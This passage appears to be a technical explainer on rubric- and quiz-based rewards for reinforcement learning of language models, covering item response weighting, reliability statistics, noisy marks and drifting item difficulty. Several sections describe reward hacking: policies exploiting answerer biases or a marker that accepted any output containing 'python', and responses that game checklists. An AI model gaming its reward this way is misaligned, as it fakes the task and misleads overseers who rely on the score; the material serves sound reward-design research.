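A reward also has to tolerate wrong judgments. Yazdani and colleagues flipped some recorded judgments and measured how much the advantages changed. They computed the cosine similarity between the advantages after the flips and the plain average's advantages before them, where 100% means the same direction. For this test, they fitted RRT's parameters directly to the flipped judgments, without the text-reading networks.

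The eight kinds of error in the table all flip the same expected number of judgments.

| Where the errors fall | RRT's lead over the plain average, in points |
|---|---|
| On 30% of the criteria, in both directions | +5.1 |
| On the least discriminating criteria | +2.0 |
| On criteria with hedged wording | +1.4 |
| On the criteria with the longest text | +1.3 |
| On all criteria, too lenient | +0.7 |
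| On all criteria, a mixture of lenient and two-way errors | +0.1 |
| On all criteria, in both directions | −0.8 |
| On longer outputs, too lenient | −1.2 |

RRT does best when the errors are concentrated in a few criteria. Results on those criteria disagree with the rest, so the fitting gives them low discrimination and they count for less. When the errors are spread evenly over all criteria, no criterion deserves less weight than the others, and estimating extra parameters only adds noise.

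Leniency towards long outputs is harder to detect because it raises many results for the same output at once, just as higher quality would. A quiz would have the same problem if the answerer did better on longer captions for reasons unrelated to their content, and no analysis of the answers alone could distinguish this effect from higher quality.

The test also shows the weakness of variance weighting. With errors on 30% of the criteria, the similarity on the medical dataset was 56% for RRT, 50% for the plain average, 44% for POW3R and 39% for DIVA. Random errors push a criterion's pass rate towards 50%, so DIVA and POW3R give more weight to the criteria that the errors have damaged.

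The differences were smaller under the judge's natural inconsistency. When GPT-5.5 judged the same outputs three times, RRT put 59.5% of output pairs in the same order each time without a tie, compared with 54.1% for the weighted sum. Most of that gain came from one dataset with many ties. The researchers again fitted the parameters separately for each checklist.

### Judging only the most informative criteria

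A program can also use an item response model to choose which criteria to judge. After judging a few, it estimates the quality of each output in the group. It then calculates how much information each remaining criterion would give about each output, adds this up over the group and judges every output on the criterion with the highest total. It repeats this until it reaches a fixed budget.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B this way, with the parameter networks fixed during training:

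| Reward | Criteria judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | All | 73.8 |
| Plain weighted sum | Random half | 71.4 |
| RRT | All | 75.2 |
| RRT | Most informative 80% | 74.9 |
| RRT | Most informative half | 73.9 |
| RRT | Random half | 73.2 |

RRT used half the criteria and scored within 0.1 points of the plain sum, which used all of them. Judging took about half as long, and a whole training step took 24% to 29% less time.

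However, the rewards differed from those given by full judging. On outputs from trained policies, reaching a 95% correlation with the full advantages required 79% of the criteria, compared with 90% when criteria were chosen at random. Choosing criteria by discrimination alone required 87% and was no better than random on two of the four datasets, probably because it ignores difficulty.

Quizzes would save less money, because a 3B answerer is much cheaper to run than GPT-5.5. Giving every output in the group the same questions may be more useful, because it removes the luck of *CapRL*'s random draws. A quiz program could choose the most informative questions once per group, ask them about every caption, and use the compute saved by asking fewer questions for larger groups or repeated tests.

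### Separating outputs and measuring what matters

The main objection to these methods is that they reward whatever separates the current outputs, even if it is unimportant. For example, a medical checklist could give 5 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and 1 point for using short paragraphs. If scores within the group vary more on the paragraph criterion than on the ambulance criterion, a method that weights by variance may mainly teach the policy to write short paragraphs.

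The risk is real because a criterion's importance has little to do with how much it varies. Tyagi and colleagues found almost no correlation between the weight humans gave a criterion and its variance, and about half of the highest-weighted criteria didn't vary at all.

Part of the objection applies to every group method, because the choice of weights matters only when the answers vary on both criteria. If all eight answers mention the ambulance, they can be compared only on paragraphs, whatever the weights are. If none mentions it, reweighting can't help either, and the policy needs better examples or more attempts.

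POW3R limits the damage in that case, because its factors can change the ratio between two weights by at most a factor of 1.5/0.67, or about 2.2. A criterion with a human weight of 5 therefore always counts for more than one with a weight of 2, but it can count for less than one with a weight of 4. DIVA and RRT have no such limit because they ignore the human weights.

POW3R and RRT both got higher test scores than the plain sum when graded with the original points, so on average they didn't sacrifice the important criteria. RRT did this even though its reward never used the points. But an average over hundreds of prompts could easily hide a loss on a few critical criteria.

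Weighting criteria by discrimination, like weighting them by item-total correlation, also gives little weight to a criterion that measures something different from the rest. A warning about a rare drug interaction could count for little, even if it could save a life. For this reason, Yazdani and colleagues limit RRT to checklists whose criteria all measure a shared quality, and suggest using several qualities where goals conflict.

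The original points are an imperfect standard too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes cases where even strong judges using a checklist prefer responses that judges without one consider worse overall. A higher checklist score is therefore only limited evidence that a weighting method preserves what matters.

The safest design is probably to estimate quality separately for each kind of content and let people decide how much each kind counts. A caption reward might have one score for objects and another for printed text, with fixed weights between them. Discrimination would then affect only how questions about similar content are weighted against each other. Most quizzes have no explicit weights, but the number of questions on a topic has the same effect. If four out of five questions are about times, a plain average gives times 80% of the weight, although nobody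 chose that weight.

### What a quiz version would need

The biggest change in a quiz version of RRT would be adding a guessing floor, a minimum probability of a correct answer. A floor didn't improve RRT's fit on judged criteria, but without one, the quiz version would treat a lucky guess on a very hard question as strong evidence of quality.

With the logistic curve and a floor, the best weight for a result is

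a × P₀ / P

where P₀ is the pass probability without guessing. In this model, a correct answer comes either from the caption or from a lucky guess, and P₀/P is the probability that it wasn't a guess. For four-option questions with a = 1.5, this probability is 0.99 if the question's difficulty is two units below the caption's quality, 0.80 if the two are equal, and 0.17 if the difficulty is two units above.

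With guessing, the plain average of three questions with these difficulties reaches only 73% of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio. Without guessing, it would reach 100%, because the best weights are equal when the questions follow the logistic curve and have equal discriminations.

A floor of 0.25 also changes the estimates in the earlier example with the Gaussian curve:

| Caption | No floor | Floor of 0.25 |
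|---|---|---|
| Misses only the hard question | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Misses only the middle question | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Misses only the easy question | 0.25 | −0.34 |

The gap between the best and worst caption grows from 0.12 to 0.55, and the caption that misses only the hard question now ranks first. Under the model, a correct answer to the hard question is probably a guess, especially if the answerer missed the easy one. The no-text test can supply the floor for each question.

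With a floor, the probability distribution over quality can have more than one peak. For example, after a correct answer to a single, very steep question with a = 2, b = 1.4 and a floor of 0.25, there is one peak at a quality of 0.07, corresponding to a lucky guess, and another at 1.10, corresponding to a good caption. The peaks are almost equally high, so a tiny change in the predicted difficulty could change which one is higher and move the reward by a whole unit. Using the average of the possible qualities, weighted by their probability, would avoid this jump. The average takes slightly more computation, but a grid of a few dozen quality values is enough.

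Every rollout in a group must also get the same number of questions. The prior pulls estimates towards 0, more strongly when there are fewer answers. Three correct answers out of three therefore give a lower estimate than six out of six on similar questions, so a caption could lose reward just because it was tested with fewer questions. Repeated answers to the same question should count as one result.

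Questions with wrong answer keys need separate treatment. RRT requires positive discriminations, so it can at most reduce the weights of these questions to nearly zero, and removing them is better.

A fair test of the quiz version would compare it with a plain average of scores on the same screened questions, using the same answerer and several training runs. The average could be hard to beat if the questions have similar discriminations and the answerer is allowed to abstain instead of guessing.

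## How reliable a quiz score is

A caption that scores 0.75 on four questions might have scored 0.5 or 1 on four other questions about the same picture. Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between rollouts rather than from luck. Test designers estimate it from how well the questions agree with each other or how well different scorers agree.

### Agreement between questions

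For right-or-wrong questions, the usual estimate is KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937. It needs only one set of answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives the formula as

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − (sum of p × (1 − p)) / s²)

where K is the number of questions, p is the pass rate of each question and s² is the variance of the number of correct answers.

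If the questions were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals, s², would equal the sum of the p × (1 − p) terms, and KR-20 would be 0. If rollouts that pass one question also tend to pass the others, s² is larger and KR-20 rises. For example, five questions with pass rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 give a sum of 1.04. If s² is 1.6, KR-20 is 1.25 × (1 − 1.04/1.6), or about 0.44.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of the test. If a test has reliability ρ, a test k times as long has

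new reliability = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Using ten questions instead of five would raise the reliability from 0.44 to 0.61, and reaching 0.8 would take 26 questions. These estimates assume that the new questions are as good as the old ones and don't repeat them. There may not be 26 separate facts to ask about for a short caption of a simple picture.

To measure reliability for training, a designer has to calculate KR-20 within groups, since differences between prompts don't affect the advantages. One group of eight rollouts is far too small for this, but if all the quizzes have the same length, the designer can average the summed question variance and the total-score variance over many groups, then apply the formula once. Both variances need the same divisor. If a program divides by 8 for the question variances and by 7 for the total-score variance, five unrelated questions get a KR-20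 of about 0.16.

### Questions and answerers as separate sources of error

KR-20 can't distinguish caption quality from a consistent bias in the answerer. If the answerer reads bulleted captions better than prose, a bulleted caption does better on every question. Results on different questions then correlate, which raises KR-20 just as a real difference in quality would.

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates such effects. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies it to the scores that two people and seven language models gave 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. Overall, the people scored more reliably than the models. The study's design has students, tasks and raters, and splits the variance of the scores into seven components. A quiz reward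 has the same structure, with rollouts of one prompt in place of students, items in place of tasks and answerers in place of raters. Items and answerers are the facets, the conditions of measurement that can vary and add error.

| Component | Example in a caption quiz | Effect on comparisons within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | One caption is more informative than another | Signal |
| Item | Few captions mention the name on the boat | None |
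| Answerer | One answerer reads better overall | None |
| Item by answerer | One answerer knows more dog breeds | None |
| Rollout by item | One caption covers the boat, another the collar | Error |
| Rollout by answerer | One answerer does better with bulleted captions | Error |
| Residual | An answerer misreads a phrase or makes a lucky guess | Error |

Three components have no effect because they change the scores of all the rollouts equally, provided that every rollout gets the same questions and the same answerers. Writing V(r) for the rollout variance, V(ri) and V(ra) for its interactions with items and answerers, and V(e) for the residual, the reliability of an average over n items and m answerers is

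reliability = V(r) / (V(r) + V(ri)/n + V(ra)/m + V(e)/(n × m))

This is the generalizability coefficient. To estimate the components, a designer first runs a generalizability study, in which several answerers answer the same questions about the same rollouts. In a decision study, the designer then tries different values of n and m in the formula to find a good design.

The variance components can be calculated from the covariance between pairs of marks for the same rollout. In this invented example, V(r) is 0.010, V(ri) is 0.12, V(ra) is 0.005 and V(e) is 0.09.

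| Two marks for the same rollout | Covariance across rollouts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Different items, different answerers | V(r) | 0.010 |
| Different items, same answerer | V(r) + V(ra) | 0.015 |
| Same item, different answerers | V(r) + V(ri) | 0.130 |
| A mark with itself | Sum of all four | 0.225 |

With these variances, the formula gives:

| Answerers | Items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
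| 1 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.36 |
| 1 | Any number | At most 0.67 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.44 |

With one answerer, V(ra) stays at 0.005 however many questions the quiz has, because it isn't divided by n. An answerer that favours bulleted captions does so equally on every question. As the number of questions grows, the other error terms approach zero and the reliability approaches 0.010/0.015, or 0.67. Adding a second answerer halves V(ra) and raises this limit to 0.80.

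KR-20 overestimates reliability here. For one answerer and 16 items, it would be about 0.53 instead of 0.36, and with more items it would approach 1.

Two answerers produce twice as many answers as one, so a fair comparison gives the single answerer 32 questions. The score's reliability is then 0.46, slightly higher than the 0.44 for two answerers who both answer the same 16 questions. The best use of 32 answers is to give each answerer a different set of 16 questions and keep both sets the same for every rollout. This reduces both errors and raises the reliability to 0.52.

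*CapRL* draws questions separately for each caption, so item variance also counts as error. With an item variance of 0.02, this would lower the reliability of a four-question quiz from 0.15 to 0.14. The loss would be larger in a quiz that mixed very easy and very hard questions.

Whether the answerer's preferences count as error depends on the purpose of the text. A caption is usually meant for many readers, so a style that suits only one model is a fault. But the notes in *Mem-α* are for an agent. If the agent will always use the same model to read them, notes that suit that model are better, and V(ra) counts as signal.

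### The ceiling on judged benchmarks

Anand measured the limit for a single scorer on benchmarks where a judge model grades open-ended answers. The study used 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, made up of 14 language models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges graded the answers from 0 to 5, three times each, because a single run can't separate a judge's chance variation from its interaction with a particular system and item. With V(s) for the variance between systems and V(sj) for the interaction between systems and judges, the ceiling for one judge is

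ceiling = V(s) / (V(s) + V(sj))

The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge from a different provider, so Anand treats the results from the other six as the main ones. The table also gives the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
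|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's screened items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

With the wider panel, a single judge's reliability stays below 0.8 on all four sets, however many items are added. If only the six current judges are counted, it can pass 0.8 on three sets and falls just short on MT-Bench. Reliability has a ceiling in both cases, but the ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable, so a reliability figure means little without a list of them.

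The form of the question also affects reliability. Anand regraded the MT-Bench answers using the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for the technical questions. On matched material, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.986. That estimate used only 11 systems and four judges, and its 95% interval was 0.934 to 1.000. Some of the systems were also much older than others, which makes them easier to tell apart, but the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974 without the models from 2023. One drawback of pairwise judging is that the order of the two answers affects the result.

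None of these figures applies directly to a quiz, because Anand compared whole systems and the judges had no fixed key for most questions. An answerer that only has to find a colour in a caption is probably less influenced by its preferences than a judge that has to choose a grade, but this is a guess until someone runs the same kind of study on a quiz.

The study does support the division by m in the formula. Anand averaged judges in groups of two and three and compared the remaining interaction variance with the formula's prediction. The ratio ranged from 0.93 to 1.11, with a median of 1.01. Extra judges have to be different models, though. The difference between the copy from another provider and its original was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the difference between distinct current models. Among five open-weight judges, models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from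 the same family.

Anyone who repeats the study should also check for saved responses. In Anand's first attempt, the service that ran the judges returned saved responses to 99.8% of the repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### Preferences that all answerers share

When all the answerers share a preference, it looks like agreement between them, so the analysis counts it as part of the signal, V(r), and the reliability goes up.

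Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found preferences of this kind when they had 16 language models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school maths lessons. The models agreed with each other more than with expert raters, and combining their ratings worsened the match with pupils' learning gains. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the mismatch, so most of it was common to all the models and prompts. A question about a caption is much narrower than these judgments of long conversations, which are difficult enough that even experts' ratings are noisy.

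*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, cites a similar finding that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. Anand compared judges with experts on SummEval, a set of news summaries. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. More questions and more answerers make a score more repeatable, but showing that it measures the right quality requires separate evidence, such as ratings from people or a test of how well the texts serve their purpose.

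### Whether low reliability means a bad scorer

Zhu tested whether KR-20, a reliability figure, can be used to grade the answerer or judge. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, including some facts from a ten-point checklist and leaving others out, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs had a usable verdict for every point.

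The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the points, but KR-20 was almost the same on its verdicts (0.522) as on error-free verdicts (0.523). KR-20 therefore can't be used here as a measure of the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would have scored about the same.

The match is partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. But the errors clustered in certain answers, which made the points correlate more and raised KR-20 again. Answers to only 13 questions were left, too few to rule out a true difference of about 0.07 in either direction.

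Simulations gave clearer evidence. Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all the answers were equally good on average to 0.68 when they varied widely. KR-20 was almost the same for a judge with a 10% error rate (0.451) and one with a 20% error rate (0.457), because the second judged a more varied set of answers. At realistic error rates, KR-20 therefore depends mostly on the set of answers and questions.

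Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, read low reliability differently. They gave seven judges several versions of each instruction, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and fitted an item response model to the ratings. Their measure is

marginal reliability = variance of estimated qualities / (variance of estimated qualities + average squared uncertainty)

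They treat a value above 0.7 as acceptable and write that a judge with a low value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Zhu objects that this measure also depends on the samples. If the texts are nearly equal in quality, the variance of the estimated qualities is small and even an excellent judge gets a low value.

Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges had values between 0.34 and 0.53 for the understandability of one set of dialogues. GPT-4o's value was 0.48, but it got 0.84 for the coherence of the same dialogues. Its value for naturalness rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A judge's fundamental ability doesn't change with the scale, so the scale and the samples must explain much of the difference.

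Comparing judges on the same samples and scale is more informative. For helpfulness on one dataset, GPT-4o reached 0.84 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.67, and the difference can't come from the samples. A judge whose errors cluster could still score higher than a more accurate one.

If the rollouts in each group become more alike during training, the quiz's reliability falls even though the answerer is the same frozen model. Replacing the answerer wouldn't help in that case. To find out whether the answerer is making errors, a designer needs texts for which the right answer is known, as in Zhu's study. Such texts also show where the errors are. In that study, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present, and five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

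### Splitting a checklist in half

Another classical method splits a test into two halves and compares the results. Yazdani and colleagues did this within training groups. They split each prompt's checklist at random, ranked the rollouts once with each half, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, τ is the share of rollout pairs that both halves put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If either half gave every rollout in a group the same score, the group counted as 0.

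| Dataset | Weighted sum of points | RRT |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Rubrics as Rewards Science | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| RubricBench | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.27 would mean that the two halves order about 63% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The full checklist is more reliable than either half because it is twice as long. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a τ of 0.27 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.41, and the Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.58 for the full checklist. For the lowest τ, 0.12, the same calculation gives about 0.3. Both reliability estimates are rough because of ties.

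On all four datasets, RRT's quality estimate agreed better between halves of a checklist than the sum of points did, although the gain on the medical dataset is within the margin of error. The gain was largest for checklists whose halves agreed least to begin with. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties. Breaking them at random wouldn't have raised the agreement, so RRT's ordering of tied scores contains some information.

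Both halves used the same judge's verdicts, so this method has the same blind spot as KR-20. It also leaves out most of the judge's inconsistency over time. When GPT-5.5 repeated the judging, about 95% of the verdicts stayed the same, but the outputs in a group were so similar that the few changed verdicts reordered many of them.

### How much noise training can tolerate

A reliability of 0.3 or 0.5 would be unacceptable for an exam that decides a student's future. Training can work with less reliable scores than such an exam because it doesn't require a final decision about any one rollout. *CapRL* gained 7.4 points with one question per image and 7.9 with two or three.

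With the variances from the invented example, a single question has a reliability of 0.044, and three questions have 0.12. Nearly tripling the reliability might therefore bring only half a point. With one question about a beach photograph, the caption that happens to mention the boat wins, mostly by luck. But the experiment used 20,000 images with different questions, and captions with more details win more often across all of them, so the policy learns to give details in general.

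Collecting more answers per caption also helped a little. Captioners trained with one, two, four and eight answers scored 47.3, 47.6, 48.4 and 48.3. The researchers attribute the weak result for a single answer to the answerer's preference for certain options, which shuffling can cancel only over several answers. The differences are small, and each setting has only one reported score.

Under RLOO, random errors don't change the average update, but they add to its variance. To get an equally precise update, training needs roughly 1/reliability times as many groups as it would with an error-free score. In the invented example, that is 6.8 times as many with four questions and 2.8 times as many with sixteen. If all the errors are random, using sixteen questions takes less total compute than using four when writing a rollout takes more compute than about five answers. That is probably common,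 since a caption can take hundreds of tokens and an answer only one letter.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which noise increases. The useful part of each advantage therefore shrinks to about the square root of the reliability, or 0.6 at a reliability of 0.36. The update stays the same size, but noise makes up more of it.

All this holds only for errors that vary from prompt to prompt. If the answerer always does better with bulleted lists, the reward will be biased towards lists, and more data will only make that bias more consistent.

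The questions can cause the same problem. The same model writes them for every prompt, so its biases in which details to ask about don't average out, even though within one prompt the choice of the boat over the collar looks random. In *LineupRL*, for example, the questions' emphasis on times carried over into the captions. The generalizability coefficient for a single prompt can't detect this, because it treats the questions as a random sample of everything worth asking.

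### False accepts and false rejects

For right-or-wrong marks, the effect of random errors can be worked out exactly. Suppose a caption either supports the answer to a question or doesn't. A false accept is a correct answer without support, and a false reject is a wrong answer despite support. Let FA and FR be the rates of these errors, and assume that they are the same for all captions. If a caption supports a share s of the questions, its expected reward is

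expected reward = s × (1 − FR) + (1 − s) × FA = FA + (1 − FA − FR) × s

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term, FA, because it is the same for every caption. The factor 1 − FA − FR multiplies every difference between captions. This factor is the pass probability with support minus the pass probability without it. Gupta and Joshi call it J, after Youden's statistic for medical tests.

With four options, FA might be 0.25 and FR 0.05, which gives a J of 0.70. Two captions that support 80% and 60% of the questions then have expected rewards of 0.81 and 0.67. The captions are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them is 0.14 instead of 0.20. RLOO's expected advantages all shrink by the same factor of 0.70. A higher learning rate could make up for this but would also amplify the noise.

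The factor J is negative for a question with a wrong key, because a good caption almost always fails it, while a bad caption still passes 25% of the time by guessing. With the same error rate for reading the caption, J is about −0.23. If a fifth of the questions have wrong keys, the average J falls from 0.70 to 0.51, so learning slows down but still goes in the right direction.

Under GRPO, the effect also depends on how many rollouts have the answer. Take a single question and a large group in which a share p of the rollouts supports the answer. The observed pass rate is p′ = FA + J × p, and compared with error-free marks, the expected advantages shrink by the factor

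J × √(p × (1 − p)) / √(p′ × (1 − p′))

| Share of rollouts that support the answer | FA = 0.25, FR = 0.05 | FA = 0.05, FR = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Both columns have the same J. False accepts do more damage when few rollouts have the answer, because lucky guesses then outnumber real successes, while false rejects do more when most rollouts have it. A multiple-choice quiz with hard questions is therefore an especially noisy reward for GRPO, and letting the answerer abstain would help most with such a quiz.

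### Experiments with wrong marks

Researchers have tested these predictions by deliberately changing correct marks, though on maths and code rather than on quizzes with a separate answerer. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5B model with GRPO at different error rates. The scores are averages over six benchmarks and three runs.

| Errors added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.4 |
| 5% false rejects | 48.2 |
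| 10% false rejects | 47.8 |
| 5% false accepts | 47.6 |
| 10% false accepts | 46.8 |

The losses are small, and false accepts do more harm than false rejects. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found the same with much more noise. It trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 programming problems, with groups of eight and five runs per setting. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model solved 20.8% of the test problems after training with correct marks. With a J of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts. This fits the calculation for GRPO, since correct programs were rare. With a J of zero the model learned nothing, and with a negative J its performance collapsed.

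Some models tolerate even more. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi also report, reversed the marks for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when all the marks were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. J was 0.4 in that case, for which the theory predicts slow learning at worst. The formula describes the average update, and a run can fail because of the noise around that average.

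How the errors fall within a group also matters. In experiments by Plesner that the survey covers, reversing all the marks in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Ties are a likely reason. When all eight rollouts are wrong, reversing every mark still leaves them tied, so there is no update. If each mark instead has a 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one changes. If exactly one does, GRPO rewards that wrong answer as strongly as it would a lone correct one. Quiz errors usually affect individual marks, since a lucky guess helps one caption and not its whole group.

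Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. With a fixed amount of training, though, slower learning means a worse final model. A penalty for moving away from the original model can also make the loss permanent, because the errors weaken the reward but leave the penalty the same size.

Marking errors that depend on the text can do far more harm than random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds by training two models on arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a marking program that rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. But when the program accepted any output that contained the word "python", one model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with correct marks. Few outputs contained the word at first, so the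 initial error rate was very low and did not predict the fall.

An average error rate is therefore not enough to judge an answerer. A designer can take captions that contain the answer to a question, ask the answerer the question, then delete the relevant sentence and ask again. The failures before the deletion give the false-reject rate, and the passes after it give the false-accept rate. The designer should calculate both rates separately for long and short captions, and for lists and prose. If the rates are similar across these groups, the errors will mostly average out. If one kind of caption has a much higher false-accept rate, the policy can raise its reward by writing more captions of that kind.

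## How question difficulty shifts as the policy improves

A question that distinguishes well between captions early in training may no longer distinguish between them a few hundred steps later, because every caption now contains the answer. The quiz then becomes less reliable even though its questions haven't changed. But a rising pass rate can also indicate a problem with the question, and the two cases need different responses.

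### A better policy or an easier item

In the first case, the policy has improved and the item is the same as before. The second case is item drift, a change in the item's own difficulty or discrimination. It has three main causes:

- The answer has leaked. A policy that answers the questions itself can memorise "£8" after meeting the same problem about pens many times.
- The policy has learned the item's wording. Captions may start to repeat phrases that the question writer likes to use, which helps the answerer match them to an option even if the captions describe no more of the picture.
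- The answerer has changed. A provider may update the model behind its service, or the designer may switch to a cheaper one.

A change in the raw pass rate doesn't show whether the captions improved or the question became easier. In the Rasch model, the pass probability depends only on the difference between caption quality and question difficulty, θ − b. If the pass rate on "What colour is the dog's collar?" rises from 50% to 73%, the captions may have become one unit better, the question may have become one unit easier, or each may have changed by half a unit. Testing more captions measures the difference more precisely but doesn't show whether quality or difficulty changed.

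Comparing an item's pass rate with those of other items can help explain why it rose. If the policy has improved in general, most pass rates should rise together, while a leaked item's pass rate rises alone. A new answerer can shift every pass rate at once, so detecting it takes a different check.

### When the whole group agrees

Group training learns from a yes-or-no item only if the rollouts get different results. If each of G rollouts passes with probability p, the probability that they disagree is

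1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all pass and that all fail. The last column of the table shows the chance that a group of eight disagrees on at least one of five items, if the items have the same pass rate and independent results.

| Pass rate p | One item, G = 8 | One item, G = 16 | Five items, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
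| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

As the policy improves, a quiz with several items keeps producing reward differences within a group for longer than a single problem does. At a pass rate of 90%, a single item gives no signal in 43% of groups, but five independent items all give no signal in only about 1%. Real items are correlated, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

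The remaining differences can still depend on very few items. Yazdani and colleagues found that all the outputs in a group got the same verdict on 52% to 81% of checklist criteria, across four datasets and three models. If a five-question quiz behaved like this, only one or two questions would distinguish between the rollouts in a typical group. In RRT, unlike in a plain average, a unanimous item can still change the size of the gaps between rollouts.

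Multiple-choice quizzes will probably have fewer unanimous items than checklists, because the answerer can sometimes guess correctly. If no caption mentions the collar and the answerer guesses among four options, the pass rate is 0.25 and a group of eight disagrees 90% of the time, purely by luck. A high disagreement rate is a good sign for maths problems with typed answers, where guessing rarely works, but for a quiz it has to be interpreted alongside the guessing floor. By the information formula, a four-option item with a floor of 0.25 is most informative at a pass rate of about 68%, not 50%.

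### Tracking ability and difficulty separately

Choosing useful items requires their current pass rates, and old estimates go out of date. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B maths model with GRPO and compared several difficulty estimates with the model's actual failure rate in fresh rollouts. All the existing methods were off by more than 0.25 on average, or about two rollouts in eight. Sampling noise alone accounted for about 0.17. The errors began to grow after roughly 40 training steps.

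One reason difficulty estimates become outdated is that a large training set leaves long gaps between visits to each problem. With 150,000 problems and 256 per step, a program that samples evenly returns to each problem about once every 590 steps. By then, a running average of the problem's results describes a much older policy. Giving recent results more weight doesn't fix this, because the problem has no recent results.

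*FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, November 2026) deals with this by estimating both the policy's ability, which it treats as changing quickly, and each problem's difficulty, which it treats as nearly fixed. Its items are maths problems that the policy solves itself, so there is no separate answerer.

FADE uses an item response model with many abilities:

log(p / (1 − p)) = z · θ − b

Here z is a list of 32 numbers that describes the skills a problem requires. FADE computes it once, from a frozen model's embedding of the problem's text. θ is a matching list of the policy's current abilities, and b is the problem's difficulty. The dot product z · θ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists.

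Each training step has four parts:

1. The program multiplies the old abilities by 0.82 and increases their uncertainty, so old evidence about the policy loses its influence within about ten steps.
2. It turns each problem's s correct answers out of n into a rough estimate of the log-odds, (s − n/2)/ω. The weight ω is n/4 if the predicted pass rate was 50%, and lower if the program expected nearly all the answers to be right or nearly all to be wrong.
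3. It combines the results from the whole batch to update θ. This changes the predictions for every problem that needs the same skills, including problems outside the batch.
4. It adjusts the difficulty of each problem in the batch to account for part of what the new abilities leave unexplained.

If v is the current variance of the difficulty estimate, the last part is

new b = b + ω / (0.985/v + ω) × (z · θ − b − (s − n/2)/ω)

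Suppose an algebra problem has an estimated difficulty of 0 with variance 1, and the predicted pass rate is 50%. The policy then solves it in 6 of 8 rollouts. The weight ω is 2, so the observed log-odds are (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If other algebra problems also went better than expected, most of this result may count as progress by the policy. For example, z · θ might rise from 0 to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 unexplained and lowers the difficulty to −0.27. If the other problems went as expected and z · θ stays at 0, the whole result counts as the problem being easier, and its difficulty falls to −0.67.

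FADE then ranks problems by

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G + bonus

where the bonus grows with the uncertainty s² of the predicted log-odds:

bonus = ½ × G × (G − 1) × (p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)) × p × (1 − p) × s²

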